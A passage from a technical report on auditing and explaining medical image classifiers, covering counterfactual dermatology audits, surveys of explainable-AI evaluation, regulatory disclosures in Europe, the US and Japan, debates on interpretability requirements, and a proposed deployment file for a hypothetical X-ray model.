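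To check one finding directly, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images by computer and measured the change in each classifier's output. Pinker images received lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was 0.17, large enough for a camera's colour balance to alter some diagnoses. The researchers could not check most other attributes this way because no existing technique could reliably add or remove, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

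The frequency of an attribute also does not measure how strongly it affects a classifier. A subtle change might affect a classifier strongly without appearing in the dermatologists' descriptions, because they could describe only differences they noticed and had words for. Scanoma agreed most with the two dermatologists about which picture looked more malignant, but other classifiers distinguished melanomas better, so agreement with dermatologists did not guarantee accuracy.

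In a separate test on outside data, none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs from Stanford clinics, which included more varied skin tones and rarer conditions than the other collections. The researchers did not make counterfactuals from these photographs, so they did not establish whether dependence on background skin or colour balance caused the poor performance. They did not repair any of the classifiers. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that such audits would give developers "the chance to correct the problem".

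Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* used generated images to study classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that could predict a patient's race. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, published in 2025, used diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to make counterfactuals of retinal images. Experts judged these images realistic, but a realistic counterfactual does not necessarily show what the classifier relies on.

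### Which classifiers get audited

These cases show that serious shortcuts occur in real classifiers, but they don't show how often. DeGrave and colleagues chose COVID-19 models because the training data made shortcuts likely. Publication probably adds to the bias, since a hidden flaw makes a more interesting paper than a clean result. Suppose 100 teams each audit a classifier and 20 find a serious shortcut. If 15 of those 20 publish, but only 8 of the other 80 do, about 65% of published audits will report a shortcut, even though only 20% of all audits found one. Three COVID-19 collections passed the sharpness and contrast tests, but such clean results are rarely published, and these appeared alongside a collection that failed.

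The medical classifiers in these audits were also all convolutional networks trained for narrow tasks. Foundation models may have different shortcuts, and counterfactual images may not expose them as well.

Limited access to classifiers also restricts the evidence. The developers of other well-known dermatology classifiers refused to share their models, and ModelDerm's developers withheld the latest version because of commercial plans, so the audit covers the 2018 version, not the one with CE approval. The researchers could extract the two apps' classifiers from the Android installation files, which would not work for a product running on its maker's server. Training a generator as they did requires gradients from inside the classifier. A hospital without such access could still repeat Winkler's comparison, which needs only the classifier's scores for two pictures.

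Neither Zech and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues report that a hospital or company changed a decision to deploy a classifier because of their findings. There is some indirect evidence that shortcuts affected practical use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models one year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. However, this is a judgement about a field of research, not a case in which an interpretation tool stopped a particular product from reaching patients.

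## Surveys of papers, practitioners and products

Surveys look at many papers or products, in less depth than audits, which examine a few classifiers. They can estimate how often researchers test their explanation methods and how much manufacturers disclose. These estimates depend heavily on where the surveyors searched and what they counted.

### How researchers evaluate their methods

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpretable". The search found 606 papers, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining a model and met the other criteria. The reviewers read the main text of each paper and recorded how its authors had evaluated the explanations.

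Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few example images that looked reasonable, while 58% measured some property of the explanations and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies recruited experts in the relevant field, or about 16 papers (5% of the total).

The 58% figure includes many papers that evaluated explanations narrowly. Nauta and colleagues distinguish 12 properties of a good explanation, including correctness (faithfulness) and coherence (plausibility). Of the roughly 180 papers that measured anything, 73 measured only one property, often coherence. A typical coherence test compares a heat map with an outline drawn by a person, and an unfaithful map can match that outline well (see section 6).

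Practice improved somewhat over the period. The share of papers with measurements rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

These percentages describe papers at leading conferences, where peer reviewers may demand more evidence than elsewhere. The search also missed some important work, such as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients at one of the 12 conferences but has none of the search terms in its title. The survey did not cover appendices, so it may have missed some evaluations.

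Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. Narrowing the search to papers with phrases that suggested testing with people left 253, each of which three people scored. Sixteen were off topic, 109 reported no human evaluation and 128 reported one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers, which is the figure behind the title.

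That percentage is probably too low, because the second search required a word like "human" or "user" just before a word like "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list included neither "user study" nor "participants", so an abstract that said "we ran a user study with 40 radiologists" would have counted as having no human evaluation unless it also contained a listed phrase. Suh and colleagues never read the other 18,001 papers. They correctly argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but they cannot tell from their data how large the error is. Reading a random sample of 300 papers in full would have been more informative. If the true share were 10%, the sample would estimate it to within about 3.4 percentage points.

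The two reviews also use different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while the 18,254 papers could include many that only applied an existing method, for example to sales data. The 22% figure is the better guide to what researchers who develop methods do at leading conferences. The 0.7% figure is best read as a lower bound for the wider literature.

Suh and colleagues' comments on the 128 studies that did involve people may be more useful than the headline figure. Thirteen of these studies did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots, and some relied on two or three experts. Many just asked people whether they found the output explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Section 7 described how poorly such opinions can match what people can do with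 an explanation.

A paper without a user study can still describe a useful method. The paper that introduced integrated gradients had none, yet four years later Colin and colleagues found that the method helped people predict a leaf classifier's answers. It may also be reasonable to test a new attribution method on planted flaws before testing it with people. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that are closer to what the network does. The counts show how much evidence accompanied the methods when they appeared, not how good the methods are.

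### Counts from medical imaging

Medical imaging research also rarely includes tests with users. In the review behind the INTRPRT guideline (section 4), only three of 68 papers evaluated a model with its intended users. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) cites two further reviews. One sorted 221 medical papers by type of explanation and found that most used visual methods such as heat maps. The other found that user studies averaged 8.3 participants and had at most 21. The paper also identifies two larger studies, with 60 and 77 participants, but not all of the 60 were medical professionals.

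A study with eight participants can show that a display is confusing, but it is too small to establish how many clinicians will benefit from it. If six of eight radiologists find a heat map helpful, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all radiologists who would agree is about 35% to 97%. The experiment with 35 neurosurgeons in section 7 was unusually large by comparison.

*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 human evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, a field that includes more than imaging. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence in their diagnoses, but they also often increased mental effort and did not fit the way clinicians reason. These findings do not establish that diagnoses became more accurate.

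### What practitioners do with explanations

Two interview studies from 2020 are the usual sources on how companies use interpretability, which is hard to learn from counting papers. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from around 30 organisations and found that most explanations in use went to the engineers who built the models, for debugging, and few reached the people the models affected. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners and distinguished model builders, people who try to find faults in models, and people who use their outputs. They found that much of the work of interpretation took place in conversations between these groups, partly to build trust between colleagues.

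In a company that makes the X-ray model, a staff radiologist might be the one to find the fault. An engineer could show her a heat map with a bright corner, and she could tell him that the bright spot was a marker and that referral centres use such markers more. Either of them might have missed the problem alone.

Interviews can reveal uses and obstacles that nobody had thought to count, but they are poor at measuring how common these are, because the participants are not a random sample and may describe their work as more orderly than it is. Both studies are evidence of how companies worked in 2020, and practice may have changed since. The duties in the EU AI Act, which came four years later, give companies new reasons to provide explanations to customers.

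Later reviews of research provide indirect evidence on whether engineers can act on what they learn from explanations. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, studied 52 papers on interactive visual tools that are supposed to help people understand and improve models. Twenty of the papers were about convolutional networks. The tools' creators commonly promised that an expert would spot a problem and fix it, so Subramonyam and Hullman recorded what happened after each insight:

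| What the paper reported | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Someone acted on an insight | 27 |
| Only an action that someone could take | 15 |
| No action | 10 |

An expert user acted on the insight in only 15 of the 27 papers. In the other 12, the researchers acted on it themselves in their own examples. Nineteen of the 52 papers described or measured the effect of an action on the model, usually as a change in accuracy, so more than 60% gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved anything.

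In several papers, researchers also consulted the same few experts when designing and evaluating a tool, and in three papers the researchers themselves served as the experts. Many demonstrations used familiar image collections such as ImageNet and MNIST, in which other researchers had already found the interesting patterns. A tool that displays a known pattern might still miss an unknown one, such as the marker. Subramonyam and Hullman closely read 52 of the 76 papers that met their criteria and do not claim that the sample is comprehensive.

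Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, report a more recent figure from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer objected that the work was not actionable enough. This percentage is hard to generalise because researchers who submit to such a workshop probably care more than most about practical use, but its reviewers were probably stricter about it too. Like the review of visual tools, the figure covers only research papers, so it does not show whether companies still use explanations mainly for debugging.

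### What manufacturers disclose in Europe

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined what the public can find out about CE-approved AI products for radiology. It covered all 14 products that an independent catalogue listed in class IIb, a medium to high risk class, on 4 January 2023. The EU has more than 200 CE-marked radiology products, according to *How AI should be used in radiology*, so the results may not apply to other classes.

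For each product, the researchers searched the manufacturer's website, the EU's device database, and open-access papers with at least one author from the company. They then answered 55 questions, giving 1 point if the information was fully available, 0.5 if it was partly available and 0 if it was missing. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1% (16 of 55 points).

The total score weights every question equally, so a manufacturer gets as many points for stating what kind of image its product takes as input as for revealing where the training images came from. A hospital that wants to know whether a product might rely on something like the marker should look at particular answers instead of the total.

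| Information at least partly public | Products (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Number of training samples in each class | 5 |
| Devices that recorded the training images | 2 |
| Comparison of performance between sites | 4 |
| Strategy for monitoring possible biases | 0 |

If the X-ray model's maker disclosed as little as most of these companies do, hospital C could not learn from public documents that one hospital had supplied most of the pneumonia films.

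Six of the 14 products explained their outputs to users. Only the company behind Transpara, a breast cancer detection aid, had published a check of its explanations. The check measured whether they marked the correct location of the disease, which does not establish that the explanations are faithful (see section 6).

A low score does not mean that a product is unsafe or that nobody has examined it. Fehr and colleagues point out that manufacturers may have given regulators and customers information that they did not publish. A hospital could therefore learn more by asking the company before buying. The researchers probably also missed some public information, because one person did all the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each manufacturer's website. They did not check whether the published statements were true.

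### Imaging products in the United States and Japan

McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, read the FDA's public summaries for 104 products that help doctors interpret medical images, all cleared between January 2016 and October 2023, to see what explanations the products gave. Two researchers checked each product. The largest group of products gave no explanation.

This is partly because of what the products are for. Triage software, which made up 59% of the sample, flags suspicious cases so that a doctor reads them sooner, but it does not mark where a finding is. If the X-ray model's maker sold it as triage software, the radiologist would see a flag on the film but no heat map.

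When products did offer an explanation, it was usually a location, such as a box or a heat map. Five products described findings in words such as "round", five gave measurements, and one showed similar reference cases. None offered counterfactual images. McNamara and colleagues counted as an explanation anything on the screen that might help a clinician understand or trust a prediction. That definition is generous, since a box around a suspected tumour does not show why the area is suspicious.

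The count is already rather old. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 1995 to 2026, the FDA authorised most of the AI devices now on its list in 2023 or later. Newer products may explain more or less than the ones counted.

Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined a larger set of summaries, for 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised up to June 2024. They did not assess explanations but recorded how companies had tested the devices. Of the summaries, 208 (29%) reported clinical testing, 56 (8%) reported a test that included a human operator, and 33 (5%) reported prospective testing, which collects new cases after the study begins. Only a test that includes human operators can show whether an explanation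 helps them, so at most 56 of these summaries could contain such evidence, and probably far fewer do.

These percentages also need some caution. Many of the 717 devices process images or are part of a scanner, so they may produce no diagnosis to explain. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that the summaries vary in completeness and may leave out tests that companies ran.

Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that even a technically thorough summary can be of little use to a hospital or patient group. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

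*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the package inserts of all 20 AI products for radiology that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None gave the age, sex, and nationality or ethnicity of the patients in the tests of the software alone, and 16 gave only the number of cases. Three reported results by make of scanner and none by hospital, so readers of the inserts could not detect a shortcut that worked at only some hospitals.

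One of the 20 products, from Fujifilm, displays its findings on chest X-rays as a heat map. In the company's test, ten doctors read 267 images, and their average score for detecting abnormalities rose from 0.771 without the software to 0.839 with it. This is decent evidence that the product as a whole helps doctors, but the test did not isolate the effect of the heat map. That would have required a third condition in which doctors saw the software's findings without the map.

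## Proposed research agendas and standards of evidence

Manufacturers rarely publish tests of their explanations, partly because no regulator has told them which tests to run. Researchers disagree about what regulators should ask for. Some want to require interpretable models. Others want to require proof of performance and leave explanations optional. A third group defends explanations mainly as a tool for the people who check a system.

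### Should high-stakes classifiers have to be interpretable?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should replace black boxes in high-stakes uses instead of explaining them. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong for some inputs, and users cannot tell which ones.

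A simple model can closely match another model's outputs while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending, by fitting a simple model to its outputs. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race is correlated in the data with factors that such scores often use, including age and criminal history. She would call ProPublica's model a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

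This argument works well against imitations of a model but less well against direct tests of it. For example, the statement "Painting over the marker lowers the pneumonia score by 0.5 on average" can be true of the X-ray model even though it leaves out almost everything else the model does.

Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. In criminal justice, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

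Both examples, however, use tables of named quantities. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and claims only that some forms of it are possible there without reducing accuracy. Prototype networks are one such form. The HIVE experiments in section 7 give reason to doubt that people can read them correctly.

She suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For the X-ray model, the effect of the stricter rule would depend on the choice of test films. On films from hospitals A and B, the black box beats the hypothetical bottleneck model in section 2, so the rule would permit it even though the bottleneck model does far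 better at hospital C. The milder rule seems more useful, provided the company has to report results from new hospitals, so that hospital C could compare the two models before choosing one.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion, recommending rigorous validation and warning against requiring explainability. A radiologist who sees a highlighted lung cannot tell which feature there affected the model's output, so she has to judge the explanation by intuition. Validation on patients like hers can provide good evidence that the product works, without relying on that intuition.

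*To explain or not to explain?* presents arguments that health professionals may care more about whether a source has proven reliable than about how it works, and that an explanation can lead them to mistake a correlation for a cause. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar warning from Babic and colleagues, who say post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding".

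But validation can miss problems too. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them could pass a trial at every participating hospital (see section 8). A trial also tests a model only under the conditions at the time, so if a hospital starts marking its films a year later, the results may no longer apply there.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a product can have both validation and explanation, so the choice between them is false. They note that trials are slow and expensive, and that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. Critics often compare AI with drugs that work for unknown reasons. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools, and that only specialists may operate an X-ray machine because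 its failures need controlling. They add that researchers often misuse p-values, and that this calls for better training rather than abandoning significance tests. Training may not be enough for heat maps, though, since expertise did not seem to help the few machine learning researchers whom Nguyen and colleagues tested.

The two sides disagree less about images than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues' case for explaining single outputs is strongest for patient records, where a doctor can judge whether a high glucose value is a sensible reason for the output. They concede that highlighting a kidney in an image does not show whether the model recognised it as a kidney. Ghassemi supports using explanations to find flaws and biases in a system, according to *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about one of her talks. *Clinical deployment environments* also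 defends explanations for troubleshooting, risk management and audits, but accepts that they cannot yet establish whether a particular recommendation is correct.

Patients who contest a decision are a harder case, because they care about one output. A heat map would rarely help them, but the provider could test their film directly. If a patient at hospital C complained, the provider could paint over the marker and run the model again. A large drop in the score would strongly support her complaint, and she would not need to understand the model.

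A rule that image classifiers must provide an explanation with every output therefore has little support. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that developers often use explanations to restore confidence in models whose reliability is in doubt, and that this can add a second source of uncertainty. There is a better case for requiring developers to investigate what a model relies on before selling it, and both Ghassemi and her critics could accept that requirement.

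### Judging interpretability by the decisions it enables

In a 2026 position paper, Orgad and colleagues propose a way to decide whether such an investigation was worth the effort. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that serve a purpose outside interpretability and that people would not have made without those insights. A heat map would meet this standard if it led the developer to blank out the marker before retraining, but not if it only led to a second paper about the heat map.

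They judge research on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely it describes an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. "Our maps could make radiology safer" is low on both. "Crop the outer 10% of every film and retrain" is concrete but unvalidated. To validate it, somebody has to do it and measure the result at hospitals like C. A reasonable action can fail this test, as cropping did when DeGrave's team tried it on COVID-19 films (see section 8). Research that is validated but not concrete is rare, because nobody can test an action that is too vague to carry out.

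Orgad and colleagues blame three kinds of barrier for the shortage of useful results:

- **Incentives.** Journals and conferences accept new methods without any demonstration of their use, and reviewers may dismiss applied work as "merely engineering". Other machine learning researchers have to improve a benchmark score, but interpretability has no agreed measure of success.
- **Methods.** Many studies use small models and simplified tasks, and compare interpretability methods only with each other. When a benchmark called AxBench made a wider comparison, ordinary prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.
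- **Deployment.** Most methods require expertise in a model's internals and access to its weights, which outsiders often lack. The most powerful models are often proprietary, so the methods are hardest to apply where safety concerns are greatest.

Their remedy is a checklist for researchers, which the developer of the X-ray model could complete as follows:

1. *Define a clear goal.* Stop the model from relying on the marker.
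2. *Identify the audience.* The engineers who can change the training data, and the regulator who will review the change.
3. *Propose concrete actions.* Collect marked and unmarked films of both ill and healthy patients from the same hospitals, then retrain.
4. *Validate empirically.* Retrain the model and measure how much the score still changes when the marker disappears.
5. *Evaluate in realistic settings.* Use ordinary films from new hospitals.
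6. *Use actionability as the measure of success.* Show that the action beats simpler remedies, works in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and gives the audience an explanation it can use.

The last step is the most demanding. A simpler remedy would be to collect more varied films without using any interpretation method. If that worked equally well, the heat maps would have added nothing to the repair, although they might still have given the developer a reason to start it.

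For explanations shown to people like the radiologist, Orgad and colleagues propose testing whether they improve people's work, whether people understand them, and whether they stay stable when small details change. They list faithfulness only among the tests for changing a model's output, so the misleading text highlights from section 1 could pass all three user tests. A standard based on this proposal should add a separate test of faithfulness for these explanations.

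David Bau, who led the work on Network Dissection, objects that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful, so researchers should follow their curiosity. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary, and they want to use actionability to evaluate research without requiring it of every paper. Their reply is reasonable for research, but a company that sells a classifier has less claim to the freedom to explore, since it can be expected to say what its explanations are for.

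Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples come from large language models, but say that their arguments apply to deep networks generally. They are probably right, but the comparisons need adapting, because an ordinary X-ray classifier cannot follow a written instruction to ignore the marker. For a regulator, they would ask whether interpretability makes oversight more feasible, for example by making monitoring cheaper than suspending a product. They also admit that the problem of verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is largely unsolved.

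### Making claims auditable

Lan and colleagues, also writing in 2026, start from a different problem and propose a system of continuous review for mechanistic interpretability. Even a concrete claim is of little use to a hospital if outsiders cannot check it, and ordinary peer review happens once, before most people have tried to repeat the work. The two proposals are not entirely independent, since Fazl Barez co-authored both.

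The system would have an online platform for results that rarely become papers, such as replications, failed attempts and small corrections. Researchers already share these on forums and chat servers, where they are easily lost. Anyone could propose a guideline, such as a test for circuits, and others would argue for or against it with links to experiments. Professional auditors could consult these arguments when choosing their own rules. To encourage people to take part, the platform would give them a public record of their reviews and partial results.

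Claims on the platform would also link to the assumptions and experiments that support them. If an experiment turned out to be flawed, software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. Lan and colleagues suggest using AI systems to trace long chains of support, with people checking the results.

An invented study illustrates how an audit can work. The study examines a model that reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. It uses activation patching, which copies activations from a run on the original text into a run on an altered text and measures how much of the original answer returns. The auditors inspect the data, check that the alterations are realistic, and reproduce the main results. They then find that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they measure the difference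 between the raw scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components turn out to have no effect or the opposite effect.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for "urgent", 2 for "non urgent" and 3 for some unrelated word. The softmax formula gives "urgent" a probability of 0.21. After patching, the scores are 2, 2.5 and 0:

before: e² / (e² + e² + e³) = 0.21, difference = 2 − 2 = 0

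after: e² / (e² + e^2.5 + e⁰) = 0.36, difference = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5

The probability of "urgent" has risen only because the unrelated word lost most of its share. The model now prefers "non urgent".

This error cannot occur for a single film in a classifier with two labels, because the probability of pneumonia then depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the probability and the difference must rise or fall together. It could occur in a classifier with many labels, so rules written for language models need checking before they go into a vision standard. The score difference is a good measure for image classifiers because adding the same function to every raw score, the trick in section 5, does not change it.

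Lan and colleagues list pitfalls and a check for each. The first four pitfalls in the table apply across methods, and the right-hand column shows how each one applies to the X-ray model.

| Pitfall | Proposed check | How it could arise with the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible explanation fails on wider data | Test it on altered inputs and other kinds of data | It holds at hospitals A and B but not at C |
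| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples and report failures | A brochure shows ten attractive heat maps |
| Researchers skip sanity checks | Repeat the analysis on random models or scrambled labels | The map still outlines the ribs after scrambling |
| Nobody tests for a causal effect | Remove or replace the component | A "marker" feature is active but does not affect the score |
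| Several explanations fit | Test rival explanations and report uncertainty | A marker circuit and a darkness circuit both match the outputs |
| Automatic labels look meaningful even in random models | Compare with random models and test causal effects | Software finds a "cloudiness" feature in an untrained network |
| Sparse autoencoder features change between runs | Train the autoencoder several times | The marker feature appears in only one run |
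| Other pathways take over when one is removed | Remove components in several combinations | The model switches from the marker to the brightness of the border |
| People project human reasoning onto the model | Describe operations and causes | A manual claims that the model "inspects the lungs" |

Other items in Lan and colleagues' lists concern the wording of prompts and would need an equivalent for images, such as changes of scanner or exposure. The benchmarks they recommend would also need image equivalents. InterpBench, for example, contains 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits, which researchers can use to check whether a method finds the right mechanism. Lan and colleagues name no similar collection of image classifiers, but the planted trojans and synthetic birds in section 6 could be a start.

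Lan and colleagues argue for starting work on standards while the field is still young, through an open process rather than by imposing a finished framework. Early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree, while waiting could leave a body of research too large and varied to organise. They also argue that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlived particular software, so new methods need not quickly make guidelines obsolete. They advise against trusting an audit system until people have tested and refined it, and cite reporting rules for gene-expression experiments and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence as precedents.

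The history of guided backpropagation supports both sides. A standard written in 2019 might have banned the method because it failed the sanity checks of 2018, a result that later studies qualified (see section 6). A revisable guideline that included the evidence behind it would have worked better than a fixed ban.

The reply justifies drafting guidelines now, but not making them legally binding. A harmonised European standard needs a fixed text because companies have to know which requirements they must meet to gain the presumption of conformity. Continuous review could supply evidence for each edition, and its public record of arguments would provide some of the openness that critics find lacking in JTC 21. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users and that they have not yet recruited any.

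### Reporting formats

A standard could use formats for reporting evidence sooner. The best known is the model card, which describes a model's intended use and performance. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2019 and wanted the evaluation to include difficult cases as well as typical ones. A card for the X-ray model could give separate results for marked and unmarked films. However, the format does not specify which difficult cases a company must test.

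*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of tests to fill this gap. Its software divides each image into patches and can rotate, cover, blur or shuffle them at random, in the centre or in the outer region. It then records how often the model still gives the right label. Other tests change the background, use adversarial images, or fill in the regions that matter most to the model. The user writes each test as a hypothesis, for example that 90% of images should keep their label after a random 50% of their patches are rotated.

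Two of these tests could expose the marker. Take the simplified X-ray model that reads only the marker and is right on 8,500 of the 10,000 films from A and B. Covering the centre of every film leaves its accuracy at 85%. Covering the outer region hides all the markers, so the model calls every patient healthy and is right only on the 5,500 healthy ones:

centre covered: (4,000 + 4,500) / 10,000 = 85%

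outer region covered: (1,000 + 4,500) / 10,000 = 55%

If a model detects pneumonia just as accurately when its user covers the lungs in the images, it is not basing its diagnoses on the lungs. Anyone with access to the model's outputs could run this test without first suspecting that the model relies on a marker in the images.

A more realistic result would be harder to interpret. Du and colleagues found that models for chest X-rays and tissue samples were very sensitive to covering the centre of the image, which they took as support for the idea that the centre matters most. But a large blank patch is also an unfamiliar input, and a model can depend on both the lungs and the marker. Their visual explanation test provides even weaker evidence, since it relies partly on users' judgement of whether a Grad-CAM map is right.

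Another experiment by Du and colleagues shows why a card should report more than an average. On images of birds with artificially changed backgrounds, average accuracy was high, but accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was much lower. A standard that borrowed from their checklist would have to rename "faithfulness", which they use to mean that an evaluation is reproducible, not that an explanation matches the model. They also note that a card cannot determine who is responsible when an approved system harms someone.

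*Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), provides a longer template for documenting explanations. The template's twelve elements include why interpretability is needed, the audiences, the method, technical and human test results, known limitations, and plans for updates. The paper also recommends that companies report negative results and confidence intervals, and watch for changes in explanations after deployment.

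The template's own example shows that a completed form can still mislead readers. It describes a lung cancer detector as inherently interpretable, but the detector relies partly on attention-based neural networks and explains its outputs with attribution maps. From this label, a reader might conclude that the design guarantees faithful explanations. The template asks for evidence of fidelity, but a reviewer could reject the report only if the template also set a required test and a pass mark.

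### A deployment file for the X-ray model

Suppose the developer retrains the X-ray model on better data and offers it to hospital C. The proposals can be combined into a short file, beginning with a claim precise enough for someone to disprove:

*On at least 95% of marked adult chest films, painting over the marker changes the pneumonia score by less than 0.05.*

If the developer tested a random sample of 59 marked films from the intended hospitals and found no exception, it could support this claim with 95% confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. It should also paint over a similar patch elsewhere on each film to check that the painting itself does not change the score. The limit of 0.05 is harder to justify. If the hospital treats 0.5 as the threshold for pneumonia, a change from 0.48 to 0.52 would alter the result but still satisfy the claim, so the file should also report how many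 films cross the threshold.

The claim covers only one shortcut. To support a broader search, the developer would run the planted-cue test from section 6. The file would list the detection rate for each cue, the number of false alarms on unaltered copies of the model, and the kinds of cue that testers often missed.

In the user test, radiologists would read similar films with either the score alone or the score and heat map. If the map made them accept more correct outputs and more incorrect ones, the developer should leave it out of the product.

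The outside-data test needs hospitals with different marking habits, including one that marks only its sickest patients and one that marks everybody. Overall accuracy would be misleading at hospital C, where a model that never diagnosed pneumonia would be right on 90% of films, so the file should report accuracy separately for patients with and without pneumonia.

After installation, the hospital would track the share of films that are marked, the share that the model flags, and the model's disagreements with radiologists. If the model normally flags 120 of 1,000 films a week, chance alone would rarely push the number above about 150. A higher count could mean an outbreak of pneumonia or a fault in the model, so the hospital should investigate before switching the model off.

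In the table, "available now" means that a developer can carry out the item with established techniques. "Available but unvalidated" means that a technique exists but nobody has shown how well it works for real products of this kind.

| Item | Entry in the file | Status | Body that could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The limit on the marker's effect, with the films and uses it covers | Missing: no agreed wording or limit for such claims | A standards committee such as JTC 21 |
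| Method: direct test | Scores before and after painting over the marker, with a control patch | Available now | A standards committee |
| Method: heat map | The technique, any baseline, and whether it uses raw scores or probabilities | Available but unvalidated | A standards committee |
| Known-answer test | Detection rates and false alarms for cues planted in copies of the model | Available but unvalidated | A public measurement institute such as NIST |
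| User test | Acceptance of correct and incorrect outputs, with and without the map | Available now | A medical device regulator |
| Outside-data test | Results by hospital, for ill and healthy patients | Available now | A medical device regulator |
| Stated limits: model card | Untested scanners and patients, and cues the search could have missed | Available now | A professional society or medical journal |
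| Stated limits: Vision Checklist | Results with the centre and the outer region covered | Available but unvalidated | A professional society or medical journal |
| Monitoring: inputs and outcomes | Marked films, flagged films, disagreements and later diagnoses | Available now | Hospitals, through purchase contracts |
| Monitoring: explanations | Changes in the pattern of heat maps | Available but unvalidated | Hospitals, through purchase contracts |

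A measurement institute could be particularly useful for the known-answer test. If each company planted its own cues, it could choose cues that its tools easily detect. An institute could keep a collection of flawed and sound classifiers, give companies access without revealing which are flawed, and replace the cues regularly. It would need separate collections for convolutional networks and vision transformers, and for different kinds of medical image.

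Retraining would make much of the file outdated. The developer would have to repeat the marker test, the outside-data test and the search for planted cues, because the new model could have learned a different shortcut. It could keep the user test only if the display and the model's typical errors were much the same. If the file linked each claim to its supporting tests, as Lan and colleagues propose for research papers, hospital C could check before installing the update which claims still had support.
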